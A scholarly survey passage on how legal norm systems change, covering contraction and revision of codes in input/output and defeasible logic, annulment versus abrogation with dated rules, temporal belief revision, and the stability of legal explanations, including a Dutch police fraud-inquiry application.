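Suppose the legislature removes the narrower norm. It must also remove the general norm, which implies the narrower one. If the legislature then restores the narrower norm, recovery requires the general norm to return as well, but this is impossible under simple-minded output. A duty for licence holders of unknown size can come only from norms that cover all licence holders, and the restored norm covers only the small ones. The norms left after the contraction would therefore have to imply the general norm by themselves. But then they would also imply the narrower norm, and the contraction would have failed.

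Under basic output, the contraction can keep the norm (licence ∧ ¬small, monthly), which covers large licence holders. Once the legislature restores the norm for small ones, reasoning by cases brings back the general norm. This works for other norms too. When contraction by (a, x) removes a norm (b, y), it can leave two weaker norms in its place:

```
(b ∧ ¬a, y)        (b ∧ a, x → y)
```

Adding (a, x) back turns the second into (b ∧ a, y), and combining the two cases gives (b, y). The condition a must be consistent, because adding back a norm whose condition is impossible restores no other norm.

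As in classical logic, revision does not depend on recovery. The Levi identity here defines revision by (a, x) as contracting by (a, ¬x) and then adding (a, x). Boella and colleagues showed that if the contraction satisfies the other basic postulates, the resulting revision satisfies the six basic revision postulates.

That theorem needs a small qualification, which follows from a point in *Norm-system revision* (Stolpe 2010). A norm requiring nothing in particular in a fire is logically equivalent to one requiring nothing in particular in a flood, because neither imposes a duty. But enacting the first begins by removing any contradictory duties in a fire, and enacting the second does the same for floods, so equivalent norms can produce different revisions. Stolpe requires equal results only when the conditions of the two norms are also equivalent.

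### Derogation from a closed code

Stolpe applies partial meet contraction to closed codes under simple-minded output and calls the operation *derogation*, the name Alchourrón and Makinson had used for their first account. Two postulates replace recovery. For derogation of (a, b), they are:

- **Input dependence:** Derogation removes a norm (c, d) only if c follows from a.
- **Local recovery:** If derogation removes (c, d), then adding (c, b) brings (c, d) back.

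These postulates, together with closure, inclusion, success and extensionality, characterise the operation exactly. They are also enough for derogation and revision to determine each other through the Levi and Harper identities. Stolpe proves that the Harper identity holds for derogation, although Maranhão and colleagues say that it cannot hold for simple-minded output.

Derogating the duty of small licence holders removes the general norm and keeps the duty of large ones. That is better than deleting the only norm on the list, which would release everybody. But input dependence also protects norms that are narrower than the one we want to remove. The original code implied both of these:

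```
(licence ∧ small ∧ rome, monthly)
(licence ∧ small ∧ ¬rome, monthly)
```

Neither condition follows from *licence ∧ small*, so both norms remain. Small licence holders in Rome and elsewhere must still file monthly accounts, so the derogation releases a firm only as long as we don't know where it is.

Revision has the same problem. If the legislature enacts that small licence holders must *not* file monthly accounts, a small firm in Rome has both the old duty and the new one. Stolpe guarantees consistency only when the facts are exactly the condition of the new norm, and argues that a code may contain conflicts that arise only in some circumstances. For example, someone who volunteers for both the fire brigade and the Red Cross will have incompatible duties if a fire and an avalanche happen at once. That seems right for commitments that happen to conflict, but it is less convincing here,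 because the legislature meant the new norm to replace the old one.

Under basic output, the two narrower norms could not both remain, because together they imply the norm that the legislature removed. Releasing all small firms, however, requires a selection function that leaves out both.

Local recovery also leaves Hansson's Cleopatra problem unsolved. Suppose licence holders must report their income and must report their debts. The legislature derogates the duty to report at least one of income and debts, which removes both duties. If it later enacts that licence holders must report at least one, local recovery brings back both old duties.

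### Applying norms with restraint

Hansson and Makinson's *Applying normative rules with restraint* (1997) uses techniques from the theory of contraction but leaves the normative code unchanged. In each case, we apply as many norms as we can without producing a conflict, and a norm that we set aside in one case remains available for the next.

Suppose the code contains (licence, monthly) and (small, ¬monthly). A large licence holder must file monthly accounts. For a small licence holder, we can apply either norm but not both. A cautious judge would impose neither duty, while another might use a principle such as *lex posterior* to choose between them. Whether the firm is in Rome makes no difference, because the selection starts from all the facts of the case. Makinson and van der Torre later added a similar restriction to input/output logic, called *constrained output*.

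Instead of keeping "as many norms as we can", we could try to preserve as many obligations as possible. Maranhão and colleagues illustrate the difference with the norms (⊤, a), (a, b) and (b, ¬a), where ⊤ is a condition that always holds and obligations can trigger further norms. Their example doesn't work, because dropping only the third norm achieves both aims. It keeps two norms, as many as any solution can, and leaves both a and b obligatory. The aims do diverge when a norm that imposes three obligations conflicts with two norms that impose one each, because keeping the first norm preserves more obligations but fewer norms.

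### Where exceptions and priorities are kept

These approaches and defeasible logic keep different information in the code:

| Approach | What a contraction removes | Where exceptions are | Where priorities are |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of pairs | Listed norms | In the conditions of norms | In the choice of what to delete |
| Closed set of pairs | Listed and implied norms | In the conditions of the norms that survive | In the selection function |
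| Restraint | Nothing, but some norms go unused in a case | In the application to a case | In the choice between sets of norms |
| Defeasible logic | A conclusion, by changing rules or priorities | In separate rules and defeaters | In the superiority relation |

Alchourrón objected that defeasible logic hides revisions. In his view, when a conclusion fails, somebody has revised a premise or the condition of a rule, and a good account should show that revision. Lists of pairs show it well, because anyone can compare the code before and after the change.

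If a court deletes a norm from a list of norms because a higher-ranking one conflicts with it, the new list doesn't record the ranking, so a court has to settle the next conflict between the same sources afresh. A defeasible theory keeps both rules and the priority between them. Governatori and colleagues could therefore study changes that affect only the priorities. In input/output logic, the corresponding change would be to the selection function, which is not part of the code.

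### Norms that nobody enacted

Closing a code under consequence adds norms that no legislature considered. For example, a code that requires licence holders to file monthly accounts then also contains the norm that they must file monthly or annual accounts. Maranhão and colleagues report that legal philosophers disagree about the status of implied norms. Andrei Marmor denies that a norm belongs to the legal system merely because enacted norms imply it. He argues that including such norms would assume that the law is coherent, which it probably isn't. Joseph Raz would include them only if the relevant authority endorsed the derivation.

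Stolpe replies that if a legal system contains only the norms on its list, we can use logic to determine little more than which norms are on the list. To reason about what the law requires, we need an account of what the listed norms imply.

Maranhão and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an implied duty binds people without being a rule of the system. As with belief bases, the distinction can matter when the system later changes. After a Supreme Court ruling disregarded a prohibition that two provisions of Brazil's criminal code implied, the legislature enacted it expressly in 2009. The new text added no duties at the time, but if the legislature changes one of the two original provisions, the express prohibition may survive, whereas the implied one would have changed with that provision.

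The compromise seems right. Stolpe's reply justifies working out what a code implies, but it doesn't show that a repeal should preserve implied norms as if each had been enacted. Preserving them in this way is how the duty of small firms in Rome survived. A list avoids this, but the legislature then has to say what replaces a deleted norm. To release only small firms, it must delete the general norm and enact one for large firms.

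### Proof systems

In *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, Piazza and Sabatini (2025) write that the development of proof systems for input/output logics is still at a relatively early stage. They propose an alternative that attaches two collections of formulas to each step of a proof. One specifies what the premises must entail for a norm to apply, and the other what they must not entail.

One example is the norm that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, the small leather boxes used in Jewish prayer. To make an exception for night-time, we add "it is night" to the norm's second collection. The exception is therefore part of the norm, whereas defeasible logic would use a separate rule. One can also check each step of the proof without searching the whole code for contrary norms.

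Piazza and Sabatini prove that the system is complete for credulous consequence, meaning it can derive every obligation supported by at least one acceptable way of applying the norms. They argue that a sceptical approach would exclude viable obligations too early. For the small licence holder with two conflicting duties, however, credulous reasoning supports each separately and doesn't determine which one the firm should follow.

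Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, automates input/output logic itself by translating its reasoning problems into questions about whether propositional formulas are satisfiable, which existing programs can often answer quickly. A prototype called rio implements the method. A drafter could use such a tool to check whether the norms left after a proposed deletion still imply the unwanted one.

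## Repealing a norm: annulment, abrogation and time

Deleting a norm from a list does not determine what happens to the effects it has already had. If a legislature repeals the norm that lets licence holders lend, last year's loans may remain lawful or may be treated as never having been lawful, depending on the kind of repeal. AGM contraction does not make this distinction.

### Annulment, abrogation and derogation

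**Annulment** removes a norm *ex tunc*, from the start, and cancels all its effects. **Abrogation** normally works *ex nunc*, from now on, and leaves earlier effects standing. Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *Time, Defeasible Logic and Belief Revision*, note that annulment typically rests on a higher norm, as when a constitutional court strikes down a statute, while abrogation typically comes from a later act of the same rank.

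**Derogation** keeps the norm and adds an exception to it. *Norm Modifications in Defeasible Logic*, by Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues, gives an example in which the tax rate in Italy is 30%, but residents of Emilia-Romagna pay 25%. A new rule sets the regional rate, and a defeater with the same conditions blocks the national rate for those residents.

Usage of these terms varies. Alchourrón and Makinson used "derogation" for contraction itself. Maranhão and colleagues use "derogation" for excluding individual rules from the valid ones and "abrogation" for excluding a whole statute. The definitions above follow Governatori and Rotolo, who also point out that an abrogation sometimes cancels some of a norm's past effects.

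They give an example about council houses. In 2006, one norm classifies people with an annual income below 5,000 euros as needy, and another lets needy people live in a council house for free. In 2007, the legislature retroactively removes the first norm, lowers the limit to 3,000 euros and makes needy people eligible for medical aid. If the removal is an annulment, a tenant who earns 4,000 euros loses both the classification and the house. If it is an abrogation, jurists may argue that the tenant keeps the house, an indirect effect of the removed norm, but does not carry its direct effect, the classification, into 2007, since that would also bring medical aid.

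### Removing a rule without using dates

Governatori and Rotolo first looked for operators that could do this without representing time. After rejecting the contraction that rebuilds a theory from its extension, they turned to operators that leave the facts alone. The rule to remove is r1:

```
fact: A      r1: A ⇒ B      r2: B ⇒ C      r3: A ⇒ C
```

The first operator contracts the theory by the conclusion B. It applies the 1999 contraction, which adds a defeater ⇝ ¬B that no rule can beat. B is no longer provable, but C is still provable through r3. If the theory also contains r4: ⇒ B, the defeater blocks that rule too, although nobody has repealed it.

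**Aim the defeater at one rule.** The second operator ranks the defeater below every other rule for B:

```
If B is not defeasibly provable, change nothing.
Otherwise add  d: ⇝ ¬B
with  d > r1,  and  s > d  for every other rule s for B.
```

Now r4 beats d, so B remains provable if r4 is in the theory. Governatori and Rotolo object that r1 also remains in the theory, whereas annulment removes a norm from the legal system. They consider the operator better suited to derogation.

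Another fault of the operator is that it changes nothing if B is unprovable, so a norm repealed when no case triggers it can still apply to the next case that does. The repealed rule can also still help other rules for the same conclusion by defeating rules against it. If we annul the monotreme rule of the platypus example in this way, the fur rule beats the new defeater, and the monotreme rule still beats the egg rule. The platypus remains a mammal, whereas deleting the monotreme rule would leave the question undecided.

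The third operator deletes the rule, replacing R with R − {r1}. This avoids all these problems and works for annulment. It removes too much for abrogation, because any effect that depended on r1 also disappears.

**Add substitutes.** For abrogation, Governatori and Rotolo therefore block B but preserve what followed from it:

```
Add  d: ⇝ ¬B, which every rule for B except r1 beats.
Add  r': ⇒ B', where B' is a new literal.
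For each rule with B as a condition, add a copy
with B' in place of B, ranked like the original.
```

In the council-house case, B is *needy* and the copied rule is *needy′* ⇒ *house*, so the tenant keeps the house without counting as needy. Governatori and Rotolo themselves object that the operator always removes B, although some abrogations should preserve the direct effect too.

They also state that the operator preserves every conclusion other than B. This is false if the theory did not already prove B. Because r′ has no conditions, a theory that gave no house to someone earning 50,000 euros will give them one after the abrogation. The order of the changes also matters. If the norm on medical aid is already in the theory, the operator copies that norm too, and the tenant receives the aid that the abrogation should have withheld.

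**Delete, then restore.** The last proposal deletes r1 and then uses expansion to add back whichever of its effects should survive. This permits any selection, including B itself. But expansion adds unconditional rules, so restoring the tenant's house gives everyone a house, as before. Someone must also decide which effects survive, which is what the jurists were arguing about.

### Why retroactive change defeats a sequence of revisions

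If we leave out dates, the history of a legal system is a sequence of theories, each produced by changing the one before. Suppose we add a rule r to T₀ and then remove a rule s, which gives T₂ = (T₀ + r) − s. If the removal is retroactive to T₀, we could try to undo the addition, remove s and redo the addition, which gives (T₀ − s) + r.

Governatori and Rotolo show that this does not work in general. Let T₀ contain only the fact A. The first change retroactively adds A ⇒ B and B ⇒ C to T₀, and the second removes A ⇒ B from T₀. What followed from A at the time of T₀ now depends on which version of the law is applied. Nothing followed under the original law, B and C followed under the law after the first change, and neither followed under the law after the second.

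A sequence can contain only one T₀, but more than one of these answers can matter. An official who refused a benefit may have applied the law correctly at the time, even if a later retroactive statute entitles the claimant to that benefit.

Governatori and Rotolo therefore represent a normative system as a theory together with a whole sequence of theories:

Nᵢ = (Tᵢ, ⟨T₀ⁱ, T₁ⁱ, …⟩)

Tᵢ contains the norms that are valid now, and Tⱼⁱ contains the norms that were effective at time j according to the current law. A retroactive annulment produces a new system in which Tⱼ is different for some earlier time j. The old system remains on record, including the norms it assigned to earlier times.

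### Rules with two dates, and rules about rules

In the second part of their work, Governatori and Rotolo build this structure into the logic. The legal system becomes a series of versions, each with its own inner timeline. The expression

(r: A ⇒ B)ᵗ @ t′

means that in version t′ of the legal system, rule r is in force at time t. The first date is the rule's *time of force*, and the second is its *time of validity*. A and B have dates as well. Each date is either transient, so that the item holds only at that moment, or persistent, so that it continues until something ends it.

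Real statutes need this many dates. Tamargo and colleagues cite Italy's 2018 budget law, which was enacted on 23 December 2017 and came into force on 1 January 2018. One of its paragraphs became applicable only on 1 January 2019, and another had tax effects reaching back to December 2017.

Legislation takes the form of *meta-rules*, whose conclusions are rules. For example, if parliament has approved an amendment, a meta-rule might give r a new content from 1 March. A rule label such as r can have only one content for each combination of dates, so two meta-rules that give it different contents conflict. This happens when one act annuls a provision and another rewords it, and both take effect at the same time. Priorities settle these conflicts like any others.

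To answer a legal question, one proceeds in three steps:

1. Choose a version of the legal system, and keep everything that is valid in it or persists from earlier versions.
2. Choose a date on that version's inner timeline, and keep the rules in force on that date.
3. Check whether the conditions of those rules hold on the dates they mention, and draw the conclusions in the usual defeasible way.

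Governatori and Rotolo illustrate the method with a hypothetical tax. The condition *threshold* means that a person's taxable income for the previous year exceeds $100,000:

```
threshold at 31 January ⇒ 50% rate at 28 February   (in force from 1 January)
threshold at 31 January ⇒ 30% rate at 28 February   (in force from 15 February)
```

The second line gives the content of the same rule after an amendment. An employee passes the threshold on 4 January, when she receives the last instalment of her salary.

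If she lodges her return on 20 January, the rule still has its original content, which has persisted since 1 January. The threshold condition also persists, from 4 January to 31 January, so the rule applies and her top rate is 50%. If she lodges after 15 February, her income and the dates in the rule are the same, but the rule has its new content and the rate is 30%. A theory without dates would contain two rules with incompatible rates and would need a priority between them.

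If she lodges in January and somebody reviews her case in March, the rate depends on whether the earlier conclusion carries over into the later version. Abrogation and annulment differ on this point.

### Repeal in the temporal logic

Each kind of repeal is now a meta-rule without conditions. Abrogation gives r the *void* content, written ⊥, which means the norm exists but has no conclusion. Annulment gives r the *empty* content, written ∅, which means there is no such norm. If the logic lets conclusions persist from one version to the next, an abrogated norm's earlier conclusions carry over. An annulled norm's conclusions do not, because a conclusion can carry over only if the rule behind it is not empty in the new version.

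Indirect effects need further machinery. With labels added, Governatori and Rotolo's example looks like this:

```
r1: lowIncome ⇒ needy            r3: house ⇒ resident
r2: needy, applied ⇒ house       r4: worksInTown ⇒ resident
```

In version 1, the facts are *lowIncome*, *applied* and *worksInTown*, so the theory proves *needy*, *house* and *resident*. Version 2 annuls r1. The conclusion *needy* disappears immediately, but *house* would carry over because nobody has annulled r2.

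The annulment operator therefore adds new literals that mark conclusions as null. It marks *needy* as null, and a modified copy of r2 then marks *house* as null. A defeater blocks each marked conclusion. A copy of r3 would also mark *resident* as null, but r4 supports *resident* independently of the annulled rule. The operator turns r4 into a stronger rule against the marking, so *resident* remains a conclusion.

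The definition has the same fault as the first attempt without dates. The defeater against *needy* has no conditions, and no rule beats it, so if a disability also made the tenant needy, annulling the income rule would block that conclusion too in version 2. The repair is again to rank the other rules for *needy* above the defeater.

Tamargo and colleagues apply the two operations to Italy's Act 124 of 2008, which suspended criminal proceedings against the prime minister and certain other office holders during their tenure. Under the penal code, suspending proceedings also stops the limitation period. Suppose a prime minister is accused of taking bribes at the beginning of 2006, and the Act is repealed on 1 January 2011. If the repeal is an abrogation, two and a half years of the limitation period have passed, because the period stopped running in July 2008. If it is an annulment, the period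 never stopped running, and five years have passed. If the limit is four years, annulling the Act would therefore end the prosecution.

In their formalisation, the meta-rule for abrogation makes the Act void from 2011, while the meta-rule for annulment makes it empty from 2008 and adds a defeater against the earlier suspension. Much of the difference in outcome comes from the different dates.

The logic can also represent the mixed result in the council-house case if whoever writes the rules marks the "needy" classification as transient and the right to the house as persistent. But they then have to decide in advance which effects a later repeal should spare.

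### Norms with an expiry date

Some norms end without being repealed. An Italian emergency decree lapses after sixty days unless parliament converts it into a law, and parliament may also end it early by replacing it. Regional governments publish calls for projects with a closing date, and often extend them when too few people apply. Cristani, Olivieri and Rotolo (2017), in *Changes to Temporary Norms*, add durations to the temporal logic and define four operators for moving an expiry date. The operators differ in what happens to the norm's effects during the affected period:

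| | Effects kept | Effects cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier expiry | Forward annulment | Backward abrogation |
| Later expiry | Backward annulment | Forward abrogation |

The names are confusing, because here the operations called annulment are the ones that keep effects.

Cristani and colleagues use the example of a law that lets people fish in ponds without a licence from January to June 2016, provided that they get one by the end of June. The licensing office is slow, so at the end of May the government allows fishing without a licence until the end of July, but does not extend the deadline for applications. They represent this change as a forward abrogation. They create one rule that runs until the end of July and a copy that covers only July, then abrogate the copy.

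This does not separate the permission to fish from the deadline for applications, although the government wanted to treat them differently. Both belong to a single rule, and the copy has the same content as the extended rule. If the law were represented as two rules, one could extend the permission and leave the deadline alone without a special operator.

### Revising the dates of norms

Another approach keeps the methods of belief revision and attaches time intervals to sentences. Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Temporalised Belief Revision in the Law*, start from a belief base such as this one:

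```
unemployed[1980–1985]
unemployed[1980–1983] → exempt[1984–1986]
```

The second sentence gives people who were unemployed from 1980 to 1983 a tax exemption from 1984 to 1986. Contradictory sentences conflict only if their intervals overlap. Suppose a new government revokes the exemption for 1985 and 1986. The revision has four steps:

1. Find every minimal set of sentences that proves *exempt* for some part of 1985–1986. Here there is one, containing both sentences.
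2. From each set, select the sentences that have *exempt* as their conclusion. This selects the rule and leaves the evidence about unemployment alone.
3. Cut 1985–1986 out of the interval of each selected conclusion, and delete the sentence if nothing remains. The rule now gives an exemption for 1984 only.
4. Add ¬*exempt*[1985–1986].

This is kernel contraction, except that a sentence can lose part of its interval and keep the rest. If the government then reinstates the exemption for 1985, the operator shortens the revocation to 1986 and adds *exempt*[1985]. But the new sentence has no condition, so the exemption for 1985 no longer depends on having been unemployed.

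The operator has five postulates:

| Postulate | In words |
|---|---|
| Success | The revised base contains the new sentence. |
| Inclusion | At each date, the revised base contains only what the old base or the new sentence contained. |
| Consistency | If the new sentence is consistent, the revised base has no contradiction at any date. |
| Uniformity | Two new sentences that conflict with the same parts of the base lead to the same removals. |
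| Safe retainment | A sentence stays exactly when it cannot help to produce a conflict with the new one. |

Tamargo and colleagues state a representation theorem that an operator satisfies these postulates if and only if it works in the way just described. However, the operator can violate consistency. Suppose the base contains the original exemption rule and ¬*exempt*[1985], but no information about unemployment, and we add *unemployed*[1980–1983]. The base does not prove the opposite, so the operator removes nothing. The revised base then proves *exempt*[1985] from the rule and also contains ¬*exempt*[1985].

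The proof of the theorem covers only conflicts with the new sentence itself, not those that arise when that sentence triggers an existing rule. One could repair the operator by adding the new sentence first and then searching for contradictions at every date.

Moguillansky, Martinez and colleagues (2024) developed the approach further in *An approach to temporalised legal revision through addition of literals*. Their operator distinguishes the interval in which a norm is in force from the interval in which it produces effects, and can adjust either. They also give a representation theorem.

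The 2019 operator can imitate both kinds of repeal. A revocation that starts today works like an abrogation, and one that reaches into the past works like an annulment. But the revised base records only the current version of the rules for each year. After the revocation, it no longer shows that the law once provided an exemption for 1985, which a taxpayer who relied on that exemption might need to prove.

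### Whether repeal is a kind of contraction

Governatori and Rotolo concluded that neither belief revision nor base revision can model repeal adequately. In *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic*, Rotolo (2010) softened this conclusion, arguing that, under some restrictions, base revision captures significant aspects of annulment, abrogation and derogation.

How much AGM helps in modelling repeal depends largely on what the repeal is meant to contract. If it is a list of norms, deleting a named norm is trivially a contraction, because the norm is removed, nothing is added, and putting the norm back restores the list. AGM contributes little here because the legislature has already chosen what to delete.

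AGM is more useful for implicit repeal, where a new norm conflicts with what several old ones jointly imply and somebody has to choose between the remainders. In an example from Maranhão and colleagues, one rule makes Brasilia the capital of Brazil and another requires the federal administration to be in the capital. The legislature then enacts that the administration must be in Rio de Janeiro. Dropping only the old rule about the administration leaves Brasilia as the capital, whereas dropping only the rule that names the capital leaves Brazil without a designated one and might affect every other law that mentions the capital.

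The comparison is much weaker if repeal is meant to contract a set of conclusions. A repealed norm's conclusion may survive because another norm supports it or because the facts predate the repeal. For example, a court that decides a case in 2013 about events in 2011 still applies a norm abrogated in 2012. Maranhão and colleagues describe such a norm as invalid but applicable. They consider AGM better suited to questions of validity (which norms belong to the system) and syntactic methods better suited to questions about the norms' effects.

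Governatori, Rotolo and colleagues (2013), in *Legal contractions*, use legal contraction as an umbrella term for removing rules, adding exceptions and changing priorities. Contraction sometimes also requires changes to the intermediate conclusions that lead to the unwanted one. Wheeler and Alberti (2011) defend a closer link with AGM. They treat norms as propositional formulas and construct revision and contraction operators that satisfy all the AGM postulates. Anyone who agrees with Makinson and van der Torre that norms are neither true nor false will hesitate to treat them as propositional formulas.

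Adding dates makes abrogation look more like contraction, because it can remove "the duty exists from 2012" and keep "the duty existed in 2011", while annulment removes both. But the postulates do not determine which dated conclusions to remove, which depends on the legal grounds for the repeal. Moreover, in the temporal logic the legislature repeals a norm by adding a meta-rule, and the earlier versions of the law remain available to courts.

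## Conclusions that survive new facts

Even after a court has settled which version of the law applies, a new fact can overturn its verdict. The opponent will look for such facts, and only some arguments withstand anything the opponent could prove. A litigant therefore has reason to ask whether an argument would survive new facts, as well as whether the known facts support the right conclusion.

### Stable explanations

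Di Florio and colleagues define this idea precisely for argumentation theories. A *normative explanation* of a conclusion is a set containing a justified argument for the conclusion and only the other arguments needed to make that argument acceptable. The explanation is *stable* if it still explains the conclusion no matter which facts we add, as long as the rules and priorities stay the same.

The added facts must be consistent with one another and with the known facts. They must also concern something that appears in the conditions of a rule but not in the conclusion of any rule. The credit theory has four such matters: whether the trader has a credit licence, is insolvent, acts for a principal, and has a principal with a licence. Whether the trader is banned is not one of them, because it appears in the conclusion of s5.

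For the licensed but insolvent trader, Di Florio and colleagues explain the prohibition with {A1, A4}, where A1 is the fact of insolvency and A4 is the argument that leads from it through the ban to the prohibition. Read strictly, their definition gives {A4} alone, because no argument attacks A4 and so it needs no help from other arguments. Listing the facts makes it easier to see what an explanation depends on, and the table lists them for several starting points.

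| Known facts | Explanation | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | s1 forbids lending | No, a licence overturns it |
| Licence | s2 permits lending | No, insolvency overturns it |
| Insolvency | s1 forbids lending | No, a licence defeats this argument |
| Insolvency | s5 and s4 forbid lending | Yes |
| Licence and solvency | s2 permits lending | Yes |

In the fourth row, each of the three other matters can be affirmed, denied or left open, giving 27 possible sets of facts. The prohibition holds in all of them, because nothing opposes s5, and s4 beats both rules that permit lending. The third row starts from the same fact and reaches the same conclusion, but its explanation fails once the trader produces a licence. Stability here is a property of an explanation, since a conclusion can still hold after one of its explanations fails.

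As the last row shows, a licence holder can make the permission stable only by proving solvency.

### Why stability is hard to check

Computing what a theory proves from one set of facts takes linear time. But with n open questions there can be 3ⁿ sets of facts, and an explanation is unstable if even one of them breaks it. Checking whether a given set does so is quick, since it only requires adding the facts and recomputing the extension, but it is hard to find such a set or show that none exists.

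Di Florio and colleagues state that deciding stability is co-NP-complete, which makes it as hard as recognising that a propositional formula is unsatisfiable. They omit the proof, but a translation like the one used for priorities shows why the result holds. For a formula with clauses C₁, …, Cₙ, take these rules, without priorities:

```
⇒ p
a ⇒ ci               for each literal a in clause Ci
c1, …, cn ⇒ ¬p
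```

With no facts, the first rule explains p. The admissible facts are the literals of the formula, and any consistent selection of them is allowed. If a selection satisfies every clause, the last rule applies and blocks p. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no selection satisfies every clause, so the explanation is stable. For the earlier formula (x ∨ y) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y) ∧ (¬x ∨ y), the facts x and y together overturn p. Adding the clause (¬x ∨ ¬y) makes the formula unsatisfiable, so no selection overturns p.

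Odekerken (2024), in *Arguing with incomplete information*, measured how long it takes to check every set of facts. For a toy theory about online fraud with eight open questions, checking all 6,561 sets took more than 2.5 seconds. Extrapolating from the measured times, Odekerken estimated that it would take an hour and 33 minutes for 15 questions, the number in a system that the Dutch police use, and more than two weeks for 20.

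### One test with every fact present

Di Florio and colleagues prove a corollary that if an explanation is stable, its conclusion is still justified when all possible facts are added at once. The possible facts are all the factual literals that rules have as conditions. The corollary does not establish the converse, which would be needed to use this test as a shortcut for confirming stability. Their comment on the corollary goes further and describes stability as the requirement that the conclusion still be justified when all possible facts hold.

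The credit theory is a counterexample to the comment. It forbids lending when there are no facts and when all four are present, but permits it when the only fact is a licence. The test misses this because insolvency hides the effect of the licence.

One could reply that the explanation has changed, from s1 to the ban, and insist that the same explanation must survive. That is still not enough when facts can cancel one another. Suppose a repayment plan approved by a court protects an insolvent trader from a ban, but not if the trader is dishonest:

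```
t1: courtPlan ⇒ protected
t2: protected ⇒ ¬banned          t2 > s5
t3: convicted ⇒ dishonest
t4: dishonest ⇒ ¬protected       t4 > t1
t5: appealWon ⇒ ¬dishonest       t5 > t3
```

An insolvent trader with a licence and a plan may lend. The explanation consists of the argument from the licence, together with the plan and the protection it gives, which blocks the ban. If we add all the other facts, that the trader was convicted and won the appeal, these two cancel out and the explanation still works. But if we add only the conviction, the protection fails, the ban takes effect and lending is forbidden. The explanation therefore passes the single test of adding all the other facts together, but it is unstable.

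The complexity result also suggests that the single test is not enough for every theory. The test takes linear time, so if it were always enough, a co-NP-complete problem could be solved in polynomial time and P would equal NP.

The test can also reject a stable explanation. A licence holder who has proved solvency has a secure permission to lend, but the theory with all the facts includes insolvency, because it is a condition of s5, and so forbids lending. This contradicts the corollary. Adding only facts that are compatible with the known ones fixes the problem. If some rules require a fact and others require its negation, there are then several largest sets of facts to test instead of one.

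The shortcut does work when additional facts can only count against the conclusion, because adding them all at once is then the worst case. Rules with exceptions to exceptions rarely have this property.

### Choosing facts to reach a conclusion

A party can also start from the conclusion it wants and ask which facts would produce it. Pasetto (2022), in *A Computational Framework for Formalizing Rules and Managing Changes in Normative Systems*, calls this the Facts Changing Problem. Given a theory, a literal that it proves, and a list of facts that may change, the task is to decide whether adding or removing facts on the list can make the theory refute the literal. In a second version, the theory initially refutes the literal, and the task is to decide whether such changes can make it provable.

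Here the rules stay as they are, and the facts change because somebody acts or produces evidence. Governatori and Rotolo objected to a different kind of change, in which withdrawing evidence about one taxpayer rewrote the tax code. Pasetto has in mind pledges between institutions, such as online marketplaces' commitment to protect shoppers from harmful products. A set of facts that would fulfil a pledge is an *achievement set*, and it is *minimal* if no smaller part of it would fulfil the pledge. In the credit theory, someone who starts with no facts and wants permission to lend has two minimal achievement sets, one containing only a credit licence and the other containing both acting for a principal and the principal's licence. Neither makes the permission stable, since insolvency would defeat it in either case.

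Pasetto's main result is that the Facts Changing Problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed set of facts is easy, as before. The hardness proof has a gap, because it assumes that if one set of facts refutes p, then no set proves p. But the result is correct if the chosen facts must be consistent, as the proof also assumes. In that case, facts that remove p from the theory built from clauses above exist exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

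Pasetto also lists some easy cases, including a rule for the desired literal whose conditions are all facts that we may add. This case is harder than it looks, because another rule may oppose the conclusion. For example, if insolvency is a fixed fact, adding a licence makes s2 applicable but doesn't permit the trader to lend.

The thesis then proposes a general framework that uses non-monotonic theories about other theories to describe revisions. Changes of facts and the acquisition of new norms are special cases.

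### Knowing when to stop asking

The Dutch police receive tens of thousands of complaints about online trade fraud each year, and analysts often have to contact the complainant again for missing details. *Approximating Stability for Applied Argument-based Inquiry* (Odekerken, Bex and colleagues, 2022) uses stability to make such inquiries more efficient and describes three applications at the Netherlands Police. An inquiry continues only while further answers could still change the conclusion. For example, if a complainant never paid, no further answer can make the complaint a case of fraud.

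The later version, by Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*, builds arguments in ASPIC+ and evaluates them with the grounded semantics. A literal has one of four statuses:

- *unsatisfiable*: there is no argument for it
- *defended*: the grounded extension contains an argument for it
- *out*: there are arguments for it, but accepted arguments defeat them all
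- *blocked*: there are arguments for it, none is accepted, and accepted arguments do not defeat all of them

A literal is stable if it keeps its status under every consistent set of further answers, even when the reasons for that status change.

#### An estimate that errs on the side of asking

Deciding stability in this sense is also co-NP-complete, so the 2022 paper proposed a polynomial-time method that estimates it. In Odekerken's thesis's description of the method, each literal and rule has a list of the statuses it might still get. The method starts from the known facts and open questions, works upwards through the rules, and crosses out statuses that can no longer occur. When only one remains, the literal is stable.

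The method never calls an unstable literal stable, but it can overlook a stable one. Consider these rules:

```
q ⇒ a        ¬q ⇒ b        a, b ⇒ p
```

No consistent set of facts supports p, because p would need both q and ¬q. The method records that q and ¬q might each turn out true, but not that they exclude each other, so it treats p as still possible. In a police inquiry this leads to an unnecessary question, which Odekerken considers better than a wrong decision.

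#### How the estimate compares with an exact method

The 2025 article tested the estimate against an exact method, which translates the problem into answer set programming and runs an existing solver on it. One set of tests used the police's own rules for fraud complaints, with 60 literals, 43 rules and no priorities. The researchers drew 25 random consistent sets of facts for each size from one to 14 and added the empty set, for a total of 351 cases. They also generated 675 artificial theories with between 50 and 5,000 literals.

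| | Police rules | Artificial theories |
|---|---|---|
| Literals that the estimate mislabelled | 69 of 1,689 (4.1%) | 109 of 714,431 (0.015%) |
| Mean time, estimate | 0.1 seconds | 82 seconds with 5,000 literals |
| Mean time, exact method | 0.1 seconds | 1 second with 5,000 literals |

The exact method was therefore at least as fast and made no errors, although its running time can grow exponentially in the worst case. Part of the difference in speed probably comes from the software. Odekerken notes that the estimate ran in Python, while the solver is a highly optimised program written mainly in C++ and C. The 4.1% doesn't measure how often real complainants would face a pointless question, because the test used real rules but random combinations of facts.

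Priorities make the exact method much slower. With 2,500 literals, the mean time rose from under a second to three minutes, and with 5,000 literals the method finished only 25 of 75 cases. These figures are more relevant for bodies of law, which rely heavily on priorities. The police rules caused no difficulty because there are few of them.

#### Which question to ask next

If a conclusion is not yet stable, the system has to choose which question to ask. An answer is *relevant* to a status if it belongs to some minimal set of additions that makes the conclusion stable with that status. For a licensed trader, only solvency is relevant to a stable permission, so the system need not ask whether the trader acts for a principal.

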